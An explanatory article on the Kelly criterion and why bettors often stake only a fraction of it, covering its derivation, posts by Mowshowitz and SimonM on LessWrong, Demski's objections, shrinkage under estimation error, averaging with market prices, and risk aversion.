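# "Never Go Full Kelly" and the case for fractional Kelly betting under uncertainty

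## The Kelly criterion and the two posts that warn against using it in full

The Kelly criterion is a formula that uses the chance of winning and the odds to calculate what share of a gambler's money to stake on each bet so that, over a long run of similar bets, the money grows fastest. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956, and gamblers and investors have used it since the 1960s. Many of them stake only a fixed fraction of the amount it gives, such as half, which is usually called fractional Kelly.

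Two posts on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and artificial intelligence, warn against betting the full Kelly amount. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Kelly criterion*, published on 15 October 2018, is a short introduction to the formula and contains the line "(Almost) never go full Kelly". SimonM, a pseudonymous user of the forum, published *Never go full Kelly* on 25 February 2021. The two are easy to mix up because SimonM's title is Mowshowitz's line without the "almost".

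SimonM presents the later post as putting "meat to the bones" of the earlier one, especially its last two points. These are that people cannot handle the swings in their fortunes that full Kelly brings, and that they do not know their edge, meaning the average profit per unit staked, given the true probability and the odds. SimonM takes the formula as given, but both points are much easier to understand once you have seen how it is derived.

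### Deriving the formula

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and a gambler can bet on heads at even money, so that a winning dollar earns a dollar. The edge is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 cents per dollar staked. Every stake comes out of the bankroll, the money the gambler has set aside for betting. How much of the bankroll should the gambler bet on each flip?

To get the highest average result, the gambler has to stake everything on every flip. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, explains why this is a bad plan. Each extra dollar staked raises the average, but a gambler who stakes everything loses it all on the first tails. Over ten flips of the 60% coin, the average result is about 6.2 times the starting money. All of that average comes from the one case in 165 where ten heads arrive in a row and the gambler ends with 1,024 times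 the starting sum. In the other 164, the gambler ends with nothing. Staking the minimum each time is safe but makes little use of the coin's favorable odds.

So the sensible stake lies somewhere in between. Since the same bet repeats, it seems natural to stake the same share f of the bankroll each time. A win at odds of b to 1 multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 - f. Because these factors multiply, wins and losses of equal size do not cancel. A gambler who stakes 20% at even money, wins once and loses once has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original money, regardless of the order.

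Logarithms turn this product into a sum. The logarithm of the bankroll goes up by ln(1 + bf) after each win and down to the tune of ln(1 - f) after each loss, and over many bets the law of large numbers pulls the average change towards its expected value. With p for the chance of winning, that value is

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 - p) ln(1 - f)

This is the growth rate, the average change in the logarithm of the bankroll per bet. To find the share that makes it largest, set its slope to zero:

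pb/(1 + bf) = (1 - p)/(1 - f)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f leaves bf = pb - (1 - p), and so

f = p - (1 - p)/b

The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. For the coin, p is 0.6 and b is 1, so the formula gives 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2. Full Kelly means betting 20% of the bankroll on every flip. With a $25 bankroll, the first bet is $5, and the next is $6 if the bankroll has risen to $30 or $4 if it has dropped to $20.

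Since pb - (1 - p) is the edge, the formula is edge divided by odds. Ben Lynn's tutorial *The Kelly Criterion* illustrates the effect of the division with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time. Betting on a six at odds of 5 to 1 has the same edge as the coin, 20 cents per dollar, but the Kelly stake is only 4% because the bet loses four times out of five.

SimonM also writes the formula in a form that suits betting markets. If the odds correspond to a market probability q, then b = (1 - q)/q, and the Kelly stake becomes (p - q)/(1 - q). An even-money coin has q = 0.5, so a bettor with p = 0.6 stakes 0.1/0.5, which is 20% again. This form makes it clear that the stake depends on how far the bettor disagrees with the market.

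### What Kelly proved

Claude Shannon had defined a rate of transmission for a noisy communication channel, and the rate had a clear meaning when engineers encoded their messages well. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) looked for a meaning that applied even without encoding. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the bookmakers have them. If the wire never errs, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the money each time. If it sometimes errs, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but after many bets the gambler "would probably be broke".

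Kelly therefore had the gambler bet a fixed share of his money each time and looked for the share that would make the money grow fastest. That maximum growth rate, measured in base-2 logarithms, equals Shannon's rate. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per message. Since 2 to the power 0.029 is about 1.02, the gambler's money grows by about 2% per message, which matches the 2% per flip from the coin.

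Kelly argued that in an endless game, a gambler who uses his formula will, with probability one, get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed share, and stay ahead. He compared only fixed shares, but Thorp reports that Leo Breiman later extended the result to essentially any different strategy, and also proved that the Kelly bettor reaches a distant target in the shortest expected time. Getting ahead can take many bets, however. With the 60% coin, full Kelly has about a four in five chance of leading half Kelly after 300 flips. With a 51% coin, the chance is only about 69% after 10,000 flips, according to Thorp's figures.

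The argument also assumes that the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly's counterexample is a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest what he wins. His results add up instead of multiplying, so he should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest average return. Kelly concluded that the logarithm comes from the arithmetic of repeated bets and has nothing to do with how the gambler values money, a claim some later writers dispute.

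### What it costs to miss the peak

The case for betting less depends on the shape of the growth curve away from its peak. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, used this coin in an experiment and calculated the effect of full Kelly betting on $25 over 300 flips. The other rows below use the same calculation.

| Share staked | Growth rate per flip | Median result | Average result |
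|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | $2,300 | $9,500 |
| 20% (full Kelly) | 2.0% | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 30% (one and a half times Kelly) | 1.5% | $2,100 | $980 million |
| 40% (double Kelly) | -0.2% | $12 | $270 billion |

The last column keeps rising because a few extremely lucky runs dominate the average. The median, the result that half of all gamblers beat, follows the growth rate. At double Kelly, the average wealth is in the billions even though the median gambler has lost half the stake money.

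For this coin, halving the Kelly stake reduces growth by a quarter, while doubling it makes growth slightly negative. More generally, when the edge is small, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly amount gets about 2c - c² times the maximum growth rate, which is three quarters of the maximum at half Kelly and zero at double Kelly. The coin's growth at double Kelly falls a little below zero because its edge is large enough to make the approximation inexact; its exact break-even stake is about 38.9%. The curve is almost symmetrical near its peak, as the rows for 10% and 30% show, so a bettor who misses by ten percentage points loses about the same amount of growth in either direction. A bettor who is off by a factor of two does far worse by staking too much than too little.

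Thorp explains that if the gambler bets less than the break-even stake, the bankroll eventually passes any given sum, though more slowly than at full Kelly. If the gambler bets more, the bankroll shrinks towards zero, even though the coin still favours the gambler on every flip. It never reaches zero, because each bet is only a fixed share of it, but Thorp reasonably counts this as ruin.

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) prove in *Optimal Betting* that the variance of the growth rate rises with the share staked, both below and above full Kelly. Below full Kelly, staking more brings faster growth along with bigger swings. Past full Kelly, the swings keep getting bigger while growth falls. They call the full strategy "rather aggressive", and Thorp's figures support that description. In his approximation for many small bets, a full Kelly bettor has a one in two chance of seeing the bankroll fall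 to half its starting value at some point, compared with one in eight for half Kelly. Half Kelly gives up only a quarter of the growth for this added safety, and Thorp reports that most people he knows of, including blackjack teams, strongly prefer it.

People without a rule do much worse than any of these strategies. Haghani and Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, told them that a coin came up heads 60% of the time, and let them bet on it for half an hour with winnings capped at $250. In simulations, a player who steadily stakes between 10% and 20% of the bankroll reaches the cap 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players did, and 28% went bust. Their average stake was 15% of the bankroll, below the Kelly stake, but that didn't protect them from their occasional very large bets. Stakes varied widely, and 18 players bet everything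 on a single flip at some point.

### Mowshowitz's eight conditions

Mowshowitz's post grants all of this mathematics and then asks when it fits a real bettor. Staking full Kelly is correct, on his account, if eight things are all true:

1. You care about nothing except the long-term growth of the bankroll.
2. Losing the whole bankroll would be infinitely bad.
3. Fixed costs are no concern.
4. No bet has a minimum or maximum size.
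5. Favourable bets will keep coming for ever.
6. Betting is the only way money gets into or out of the bankroll.
7. You can handle the swings.
8. You know your edge exactly.

He adds that at least seven of the eight "are almost never true". An extra dollar does matter less to a richer person, he writes, but its value declines much more slowly than the first condition requires, and someone who loses the whole bankroll will survive. Tiny bankrolls aren't worth the time they take. Markets always have a maximum bet, and other people start adjusting the odds to your behaviour long before you reach it. Opportunities run out, if only because people die. Most people can earn money elsewhere and top up the bankroll. Of the last two conditions, he says flatly that you can't handle the swings and don't know your edge.

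Of the eight, only the last is about knowledge. The first, second and seventh concern the bettor's taste for risk, that is, what they want from the money and how large a fall in bankroll they can tolerate. The other four are practical limits involving costs, bet sizes, the supply of bets and outside income.

When one of these conditions fails, the right stake is not always smaller, though a heading like "never go full Kelly" can suggest otherwise. A bettor who can bear losing everything, or whose salary will refill the bankroll next month, has reason to stake more than the formula gives. Readers of Mowshowitz's post raised this about the first two conditions, and he agreed that some of his points favour taking more risk. Only the last two failures clearly call for a smaller stake, and SimonM took up those two.

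Mowshowitz's practical advice is therefore narrower than his slogan. For someone growing a bankroll that cannot be replenished, he treats full Kelly as the most anyone could reasonably stake and puts the "sane range" at 25% to 50% of it. He says bettors should be highly suspicious of anything above half. With the 60% coin, his range means staking 5% to 10% of the bankroll. If the coin really is a 60% coin, this keeps 43% to 75% of the maximum growth rate, so a bettor at the lower end gives up more than half of it.

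He justifies that tradeoff with his eighth condition, which he calls the most important reason of all to limit the stake. A bettor who regularly overestimates a real edge can end up losing money, while one who underestimates it still gets rich, a bit later. *Never Go Full Kelly* tries to quantify this. SimonM proposes one reduction for uncertainty about the probability and another for information the market may have, with a further cut for anyone who finds the swings too much. SimonM thinks basically everyone needs both kinds of caution.

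## Betting less because your probability is only an estimate

SimonM's first argument for staking less is that a bettor has only an estimate of the chance of winning, and that estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Staking too much does more damage than staking too little, so the bettor should stake less than the Kelly formula gives for the estimate.

Mowshowitz argues that overbetting can turn a winner into a loser. For example, if a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the right stake at even money is 10% of the bankroll, which earns about 0.5% per flip. A bettor who thinks the chance is 62% stakes 24% and loses about 0.5% per flip, even though every flip is in the bettor's favour. A bettor who thinks it is only 52% stakes 4% and still gains 0.32%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, also warns that the expected gain falls quickly if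 an overestimated edge makes the stake too large.

The growth curve is nearly symmetrical close to its peak, so a small overbet reduces growth about as much as an equally small underbet. A bettor who believes the chance of winning is 58% stakes 16% and gains 0.32% per flip, the same as the one who believes it is 52%. Smaller stakes can still help, because cutting every stake by the same proportion takes more off the large stakes, which tend to come from overestimates.

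### Baker and McHale's shrinkage factor

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, model this uncertainty by holding the true chance fixed and letting the bettor's estimate vary around it. For each estimate, the bettor calculates the Kelly stake and multiplies it by a shrinkage factor, k. Baker and McHale then look for the k that gives the highest average growth rate across all the estimates the bettor might have made.

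In the research notes *Fractional Kelly*, Morse redid the calculation for a true chance of 70% at even money. The best k is about one half when estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points, and close to one when they miss by 5. Baker and McHale prove that in their model some shrinking is always best, whatever the distribution of the errors. Morse notes that the proof assumes the bettor can bet on the other side when the estimate falls below the market's price, which not every bookmaker allows.

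Baker and McHale also compared shrunken stakes with raw Kelly stakes in a simulation and on tennis betting data, and the shrunken stakes did better in both. The tennis result is stronger evidence, because the simulation used true chances set in advance. It suggests that stakes based on raw estimates were too large, but it can't show whether it is best to shrink the stake or improve the probability estimate.

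SimonM takes a rule of thumb from their paper:

k = SR²/(1 + SR²)

Here SR is the edge divided by the standard error of its estimate, that is, by the typical size of the miss. For a small edge e at even money, the rule takes only a few lines to derive. Staking a share f of the bankroll gives a growth rate of about ef - f²/2, and the Kelly stake equals the estimated edge. If the estimates average e and have standard error s, their squares average e² + s². A bettor who multiplies every stake by k therefore grows at about

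ke² - k²(e² + s²)/2

and this is highest at k = e²/(e² + s²), which is SimonM's formula with SR = e/s. It agrees with Morse's curves. A 70% coin has an edge of 0.4, and a 20-point error in the probability is an error of 0.4 in the edge, so SR is 1 and k is one half. With a 5-point error SR is 4 and k is 0.94.

At k = 1 the expression becomes e²/2 - s²/2, so estimation error reduces a full Kelly bettor's growth by s²/2. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) found the same pattern in several other betting models. In many of them, the loss from misjudged probabilities rises with the square of the error, so halving the error removes three quarters of the loss.

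Suppose the true chance is 55%, and the bettor's estimates come out at 50% or 60% equally often. Full Kelly stakes nothing on the low estimates and 20% on the high ones. Since 20% is double the right stake, growth on the high estimates is about zero, and so is growth overall. Half Kelly stakes 10% on the high estimates and earns 0.5% on each of them, so it grows at 0.25% per bet overall. The formula also gives half Kelly, because the edge and its standard error are both 0.1, so SR is 1 and k is one half.

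However, the formula needs the true edge, which the bettor doesn't know. If the bettor uses the estimated edge instead, an estimate of 60% gives an SR of 2 and a k of 0.8. The stake is then 16%, and growth falls to 0.16% per bet. An overestimate increases both the stake and the bettor's confidence in it.

### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the whole argument in the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*. He doubted that uncertainty about a probability matters beyond the probability itself. The growth rate, p ln(1 + bf) + (1 - p) ln(1 - f), is linear in p, so a bettor who is unsure of p can average the expression over every value p might take, and the result depends only on the average of p. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean when it accounts for all the bettor's evidence.

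A coin that is equally likely to have a 50% or a 70% chance of heads has an average chance of 60%. The best stake on heads at even money is 20% of the bankroll, the same as for a coin known to land heads 60% of the time. Demski writes that "p already prices that in", referring to the bettor's uncertainty. He says full Kelly does seem too high to him in some sense, but he doesn't think uncertainty about the probability shows that it is.

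He grants that uncertainty affects later bets, because an unsure bettor has more to learn from each result. If the first flip of the 50%-or-70% coin comes up tails, the average chance drops to 57.5% and the next stake to 15%. If it comes up heads, the next stake rises to 23%. With the known 60% coin, the stake would stay at 20% after either result. Sid Browne and Ward Whitt had covered this case in 1996, in *Portfolio Choice and the Bayesian Kelly Criterion*. They proved that for repeated bets with an unknown chance of winning, a bettor with logarithmic utility (one who values each doubling of wealth equally) should always bet full Kelly on the current posterior mean. Each bet can be optimised separately because the logarithm of the final bankroll is a sum with one term per bet, and the bettor sees how each flip lands regardless of the stake.

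SimonM replied that the two of them were computing different averages. The first, which Baker and McHale use, holds the true chance fixed and averages over the estimates a bettor might have made. It leads to staking less than Kelly. The second treats the bettor's estimate as the probability of winning, which leads back to full Kelly. SimonM defended the first, arguing that an estimate that is too high costs the bettor more than one that is too low. SimonM also wrote that "Being calibrated isn't the same as being right", and said the bettor in question was calibrated all along, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time.

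Demski answered that the argument fails if it grants that the estimates are calibrated. If bets rated at 60% win 60% of the time, then over a long run full Kelly on those ratings beats any other rule that uses no further information. He compared the dispute to an old one in statistics, over whether to judge a method by how it performs for each possible true value or by what the person using it should believe. He thinks the second standard is right because a bettor has to choose a stake knowing only the estimate, not the truth. Morse became similarly uneasy about the Baker and McHale calculation while working through it, and felt that it was neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

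### Unbiased estimates and calibrated ones

The 55% example shows that Demski is right about this. The estimates there are unbiased, since 50% and 60% average out to the true 55%. But they are not calibrated, because bets rated at 50% and bets rated at 60% both win 55% of the time. Whenever estimates vary around a fixed true probability, the high ones are too high. Baker and McHale's model and SimonM's calibrated bettor are therefore incompatible unless the estimates contain no error.

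A bettor who noticed the problem could correct the probability estimate instead of the stake. Every bet in the example has a 55% chance, so the bettor should stake 10% every time, including when the raw estimate is 50%.

| Rule | Stake when the estimate is 50% | Stake when the estimate is 60% | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly on the estimate | 0% | 20% | 0.00% |
| Formula with the estimated edge | 0% | 16% | 0.16% |
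| Half Kelly, or the formula with the true edge | 0% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Full Kelly on the corrected probability | 10% | 10% | 0.50% |

With half Kelly, the bettor already stakes the right amount on the high estimates. The bettor skips the other half of the bets, which look worthless but are just as good. No shrinkage factor can recover those bets, because any fraction of a zero stake is zero.

This comparison is a little unfair to half Kelly because only the corrected bettor knows that the true chance is always 55%. Suppose instead that the true chance is 45% on half of the bets and 55% on the rest, that estimates are still five points too high or too low, and that the bettor can back either side. An estimate of 60% can then only come from a 55% bet, and one of 40% only from a 45% bet. An estimate of 50% is equally likely to come from either, so its posterior mean is 50%. Full Kelly on these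 corrected probabilities means staking 10% when the estimate is 60% or 40%, and nothing when it is 50%. Half Kelly on the raw estimates gives the same stakes, because the true chances are centred on the market's 50%.

Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, prove a general version of this for investments, using an approximation to logarithmic utility. Staking a fraction of Kelly on an estimated return gives the same portfolio as staking full Kelly on an estimate moved part of the way towards the return on cash. For a single investment, the adjustment they find best gives the same fraction as SimonM's formula. They also ran a thousand simulations of portfolios of 25 randomly chosen large American stocks. An investor with improved estimates of average return lost far less growth than one with raw estimates, even though the second investor knew exactly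 how the stocks varied together. They conclude that fractional Kelly does well in practice mainly because it reduces estimation error, and that its lower risk contributes little.

Correcting the probability and halving the stake serve the same purpose, so doing both shrinks the stake twice. In the 55% example, a bettor who corrects the probability to 55% and then halves the stake bets 5% and earns 0.375%, a quarter less than they would earn by only correcting the probability.

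### Where uncertainty still lowers the stake

It is still unsafe to put a raw estimate into the Kelly formula. Bettors look through many possible bets and pick the ones where their estimated probability is higher than the odds imply, and those are disproportionately the ones they have overestimated. Suppose that every bet on offer is a fair coin at even money, and that half of the estimates are five percentage points too high and half are five points too low. Half of the bets will then look like 55% chances. Full Kelly stakes 10% of the bankroll on each of these and loses 0.5% of the bankroll per bet. Half Kelly cuts the loss to about 0.13%, but the correct stake is zero because the bets have no edge.

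Grant and Johnstone simulated a mistake of this kind in *Underbetting the Market*. Their investor believes that an even-money bet wins 60% of the time when the true figure is 52.5%, and cash earns 5% per period. At 52.5%, the bet's average return equals that of cash, so the investor has no edge. Full Kelly grows at 3.8% per bet and ends up behind cash in about six simulations out of ten. Staking 30% of Kelly grows at 4.9%, still slightly worse than not betting. In a similar example in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), half Kelly corrects the overbetting on a good opportunity but still stakes some money on one that loses on average.

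Bookmakers face the same problem, because gamblers choose which of their prices to bet against. In one of Aldous and Bruss's models, gamblers' opinions are spread evenly within ten percentage points of the true chance. A bookmaker who knows the true chance should quote prices 3.3 points above and below it. A bookmaker whose estimate is typically off by three points should quote prices 5.2 points above and below that estimate. Allowing for this error clearly increases the bookmaker's profit in the model, though Aldous and Bruss doubt whether a bookmaker could measure the error well enough to do so.

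Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, observe that sports bettors often overestimate their chances, and derive several modified stakes. All are below Kelly in the cases they study, but their size varies a lot with the loss function, the rule for scoring how bad a wrong stake is. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, ties the size of the cut to how extensively the trader has searched for a strategy. A given amount of past data can support only a limited number of tests before the best-looking strategy is likely to be a fluke, and a trader who has reached that limit should stake at most half Kelly.

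Selection makes the estimate wrong, and in principle a Bayesian, someone who averages over everything the true chance might be, would correct the probability. Uncertainty can also matter when the probability is right, if many bets share one unknown edge and the bettor's utility isn't logarithmic.

A bettor whose utility is minus one divided by wealth is hurt twice as much by halving the bankroll as helped by doubling it. On a known 60% coin, this bettor should stake about 10% of the bankroll, regardless of the number of flips. On the coin that is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the best stake for a single flip is also 10%. But if the bettor must choose one share in advance and use it for every flip, the best stake drops to about 8.5% for ten flips and 3.7% for a hundred. This is because every flip is a bad bet if the coin is the 50% one, and the losses accumulate instead of averaging out.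 A bettor with logarithmic utility would stake 20% in all of these cases. Baker and McHale also look at other utility functions, and they consider stakes that increase under uncertainty as well as ones that decrease.

The last reason for caution is that the correction itself may be unreliable. To turn an estimate of 60% into a posterior mean, the bettor needs a prior, which is a view, formed before looking at this bet, of how large real edges tend to be. Demski suggests checking how often past forecasts at each probability came true, but this takes a lot of forecasts. With a hundred past bets rated at 60%, the observed winning rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the bettor can hardly tell whether those bets win 60% of the time or only 55%. Demski's imagined opponent also points out that a good record can stop being a reliable guide when circumstances change suddenly.

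A small change to a prior can greatly change how much a Kelly bettor should stake. Grant and Johnstone took 1,182 months of American stock returns and classed the worst 2.5% as bad months. An investor with logarithmic utility who trusts the historical record should borrow to hold 221% of their wealth in shares. If bad months came 6% of the time, the same investor should hold only 25%. The investor bets full Kelly in both cases, so the whole reduction comes from raising the probability of a bad month by 3.5 percentage points.

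Some methods build this caution into the choice of stakes. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) tested several on races with many runners. Robust optimisation, which picks stakes that perform well even if the true chances are somewhat worse than estimated, had the highest returns and staked much less than standard Kelly. Bill Benter, who made a business of betting on horse races with statistical models, used the simpler method of staking a fraction of Kelly to make his results less sensitive to estimation error, according to *KellyBench* (2026), a betting test for AI systems. A fixed fraction is a reasonable substitute for correcting a probability when the bettor can't say how far to correct it, but it is a poor addition when the bettor has already corrected the probability well.

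## Betting less because the market knows something, or because you dislike risk

Even a bettor who can't check their own track record can compare their estimate with the market price. Whoever offers the bet thinks it is fair or better for themselves, and may know something the bettor doesn't. SimonM therefore recommends moving the estimate some way towards the market's probability before betting. A bettor may also stake less because they dislike large swings, and this separate reason applies even when they know the odds exactly.

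### Averaging your probability with the market's

With p for the bettor's probability and q for the market's, the Kelly stake is (p - q)/(1 - q). Suppose the bettor gives their own estimate a weight of α, gives the market the remaining 1 - α, and bets on the average, αp + (1 - α)q. Subtracting q from this leaves α(p - q), so the stake becomes

α(p - q)/(1 - q)

This is exactly α times the original stake, whatever the odds.

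To choose α, *Never Go Full Kelly* treats the two probabilities as two measurements of the true chance, each with a normally distributed error. The standard way to combine such measurements is to weight each by one over its variance. If B is the typical size of the bettor's error and M is the market's, this gives

α = M²/(B² + M²)

A bettor who knows as much as the market, but different things, should bet half Kelly. One whose information is worth half as much as the market's should bet a third of Kelly. Only someone who knows everything the market knows and something more should bet full Kelly. A bettor who knows nothing the market doesn't should not bet. The fraction of full Kelly to bet, α, falls quickly as the bettor's errors grow relative to the market's, because the errors are squared. If the bettor is typically off by ten percentage points and the market by five, α is only one fifth.

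The formula assumes that the bettor's errors are independent of the market's, but bettors and markets often rely on the same polls or form guide. If the ten-point bettor's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the market's, the bettor's estimate should get zero weight, because it is no better than the market's estimate with noise added.

Averaging can also be too cautious. SimonM imagines two people investigating a murder. One has found a bloody sock and thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob is the killer, while the other has overheard a conversation and thinks the chance is 20%. If the chance was 5% before either clue and the clues are independent, together they raise it to 76%, which is higher than either estimate. But a bettor can rarely do this calculation, because they see the market's price and not the evidence behind it. Averaging makes more sense when both sides have seen similar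 evidence and interpret it differently.

SimonM quotes Mowshowitz's review of the 2020 presidential race, which considers a case where the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gives one side a 90% chance and the market gives it 62%. Mowshowitz would blend the two into an estimate of about 80%. A bettor who fully trusted FiveThirtyEight would stake 74% of the bankroll, while one who used the blend would stake 47%, so α is 18/28, or about 0.64. If 80% is right, staking 74% gives up about three fifths of the available growth. A loss would also leave that bettor with 26% of the bankroll instead of 53%.

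Mowshowitz also considers a case where the model gives one side 62% and the market gives the other side 62%. He would call that race even, which makes α one half. His two answers agree better if the bettor averages log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 - p), an alternative SimonM suggests. The weights are then 0.53 and 0.5, so he trusts the model and the market about equally. But averaging log-odds no longer shrinks the stake by exactly α.

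Some evidence supports weighting the model and the market equally. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) compared seven months of daily forecasts for the 2020 battleground states from a statistical model and a prediction market. A simple average of the two did better overall than either alone. The market did better months before the election and the model did better closer to it, which fits Mowshowitz's plan to trust the market more when the vote is far away.

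An average can do this even though it never beats both forecasts for the same state on the same day. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave them 90% and 50% while the other gave them 50% and 90%. Each forecaster has an average squared error of 0.13, but a forecast of 70% for both events has an error of only 0.09. Crane and Vinson found in *Models vs. Markets* that FiveThirtyEight and the market PredictIt were about equally accurate in 2020, with the model ahead on a market-based score when fees were ignored. But both studies cover a single election, and state results tend to move together, so the case for equal weights is fairly weak.

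### One correction or two

In a comment on SimonM's post, Demski pointed out that averaging with the market is "actually full Kelly in terms of our final probability estimate". The post also describes its reductions as a way to reach a better full Kelly stake. A fixed fraction is therefore right only if α is the same in every market. Someone who always bets half Kelly because the market knows something is assuming that, in every market, they are exactly as well informed as that market.

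The same point resolves an example SimonM used against Demski. A person who calls every match 50-50 may be perfectly calibrated but clearly shouldn't bet against someone who follows the sport. SimonM took this to show that uncertainty matters even for calibrated bettors. Demski replied that the person should refuse the bet because the other side knows more, which in the formula means α is zero.

SimonM recommends applying both α and the shrinkage factor k. In the model with normal errors, this corrects for the same error twice. The factor k can be written as e²/(e² + s²), where e is the true edge and s is the typical error in the bettor's estimate of it. The bettor has an edge only because the market's price is wrong, so the typical size of e depends on the market's error, M, while s depends on the bettor's error, B. Substituting M for e and B for s gives M²/(M² + B²), which is α. SimonM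 notices the connection, writing "Our edge is the market error, our error is the market's edge", but still lists the two adjustments separately.

If a bettor is as accurate as the market, half Kelly is right, and cutting the stake for both reasons reduces it to a quarter of Kelly. In the election example, a second cut of the same size reduces the stake from 47% to 30% and gives up about 15% of the growth. A bettor who suspects that an α of 0.64 is too generous would do better to lower α than to make a second cut.

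### Disliking risk

Full Kelly can be unpleasant even with perfect information. On the 60% coin, three tails in a row cost a full Kelly bettor 49% of the bankroll, and the average wait for such a run is about 24 flips.

Economists often describe people's attitudes to such losses with a model called constant relative risk aversion. In this model, a person feels the same about risking a given share of their wealth whether they are rich or poor, and a coefficient γ measures how much they dislike the risk. The utility of wealth w is

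w^(1 - γ)/(1 - γ)

with the logarithm taking over at γ = 1. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average wealth, has a γ of zero; Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took roughly this view of money for charity.

For a small edge e at even money, a bettor of this kind should stake the share f that maximises approximately ef - γf²/2. That share is e/γ, or about 1/γ of the Kelly stake, which is e. With γ = 2, the utility is minus one divided by wealth, so a bettor with that utility stakes close to half Kelly on the 60% coin. The approximation is slightly worse for bigger edges. On a 75% chance at even money, the same bettor should stake 27%, while half Kelly is 25%. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, notes that the match between fractional Kelly and this kind of utility is exact when investment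 returns are lognormal.

Thorp provides formulas for the risks. If a bettor stakes c times Kelly in many small bets, the chance that the bankroll ever drops to a fraction x of its starting value is

x^(2/c - 1)

The exponent is 1 at full Kelly, which gives Thorp's one in two chance of ever losing half the bankroll, and 3 at half Kelly, which gives his one in eight chance. The table uses this formula and a related one for the chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it.

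| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Matching γ | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 94% | 31% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |

Going from full Kelly to three quarters gives up only 6% of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the bankroll from 50% to 31%. Staking less also makes it easier to get into profit and stay there. On the 60% coin, a half Kelly bettor needs about 170 flips to have a 98% chance of being in profit, compared with about 390 for a full Kelly bettor.

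Full Kelly remains risky even over a long series of bets. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulated runs, each starting with $1,000 and consisting of 700 bets with a 14% edge. The median final bankroll was about $17,300 with full Kelly and $8,000 with half Kelly. Full Kelly ended with more than $100,000 in 166 runs, while half Kelly did so only once. But full Kelly's worst run ended with $18, and it failed to make a profit in 13% of the runs, compared with about 5% for half Kelly.

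Thorp adds that gamblers in a deep slump generally quit or can no longer afford the minimum bet. A full Kelly bettor has about an even chance of losing half the starting bankroll at some point, and anyone who quits then misses the later growth that makes the strategy attractive.

Haghani and Dewey think most people are less tolerant of risk than the logarithm implies, which would make γ greater than 1. The players in their coin-flip experiment staked less than Kelly on average, which fits that view. But much of the betting had little to do with taste for risk. Forty-one of the 61 players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times, even though they had been told in the instructions that heads was the better side. The average payout was $91, while a steady bettor could expect nearly $240. Even among the five players who said they had heard of Kelly, two did little better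 than double their money or break even.

Because winnings were capped, steady bettors also did equally well at half and full Kelly, while betting 5% or 40% every time lowered their chance of reaching the cap to about 70%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for following a rule than for using any particular fraction.

### Whether Kelly is only logarithmic utility

If the best stake depends on γ, full Kelly seems right only for people with logarithmic utility. Kelly denied that his rule depended on how a gambler values money, and SimonM defended a similar view in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*. Demski disagreed in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* (1 March 2021).

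SimonM starts with a stock that is equally likely to rise 50% or fall 40% each day. It gains 5% a day on average, but one rise and one fall multiply the investor's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Someone who puts everything into the stock will almost certainly lose money over time. Over the same two days, someone who keeps 10% of their money in it gains 0.8%, and someone who keeps the Kelly share of 25% in it gains 1.25%. SimonM argues that people who bet repeatedly need to allow for this effect, whether or not they know their utility function.

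Demski replies that repetition alone doesn't lead to Kelly. Someone who wants the highest average should still stake everything every time, no matter how many bets there are or how certain ruin becomes. Demski says that if this seems crazy, it is because we don't value money that way, and it should seem just as crazy for a single bet.

Another defence of Kelly is that it maximises median wealth in the long run. Demski illustrates the problem with judging bets by their median outcome, using a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. A player who starts with $100 and always bets half their money ends with exactly $100 after 50 heads and 50 tails. One more head and one fewer tail leaves $400, while the reverse leaves $25. Those two outcomes average $212.50, so planning only for the $100 median leaves out large gains and losses. In general, maximising the median takes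 no account of how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

The physicist Ole Peters and his followers suggest averaging one person's growth over time instead of averaging over possible outcomes. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a 2023 post, makes a similar argument and treats the logarithm as just a mathematical trick for finding the maximum. Demski objects that Peters chooses to average the ratio of today's money to yesterday's when he could have chosen the difference, and that using the ratio is already a way of taking the logarithm.

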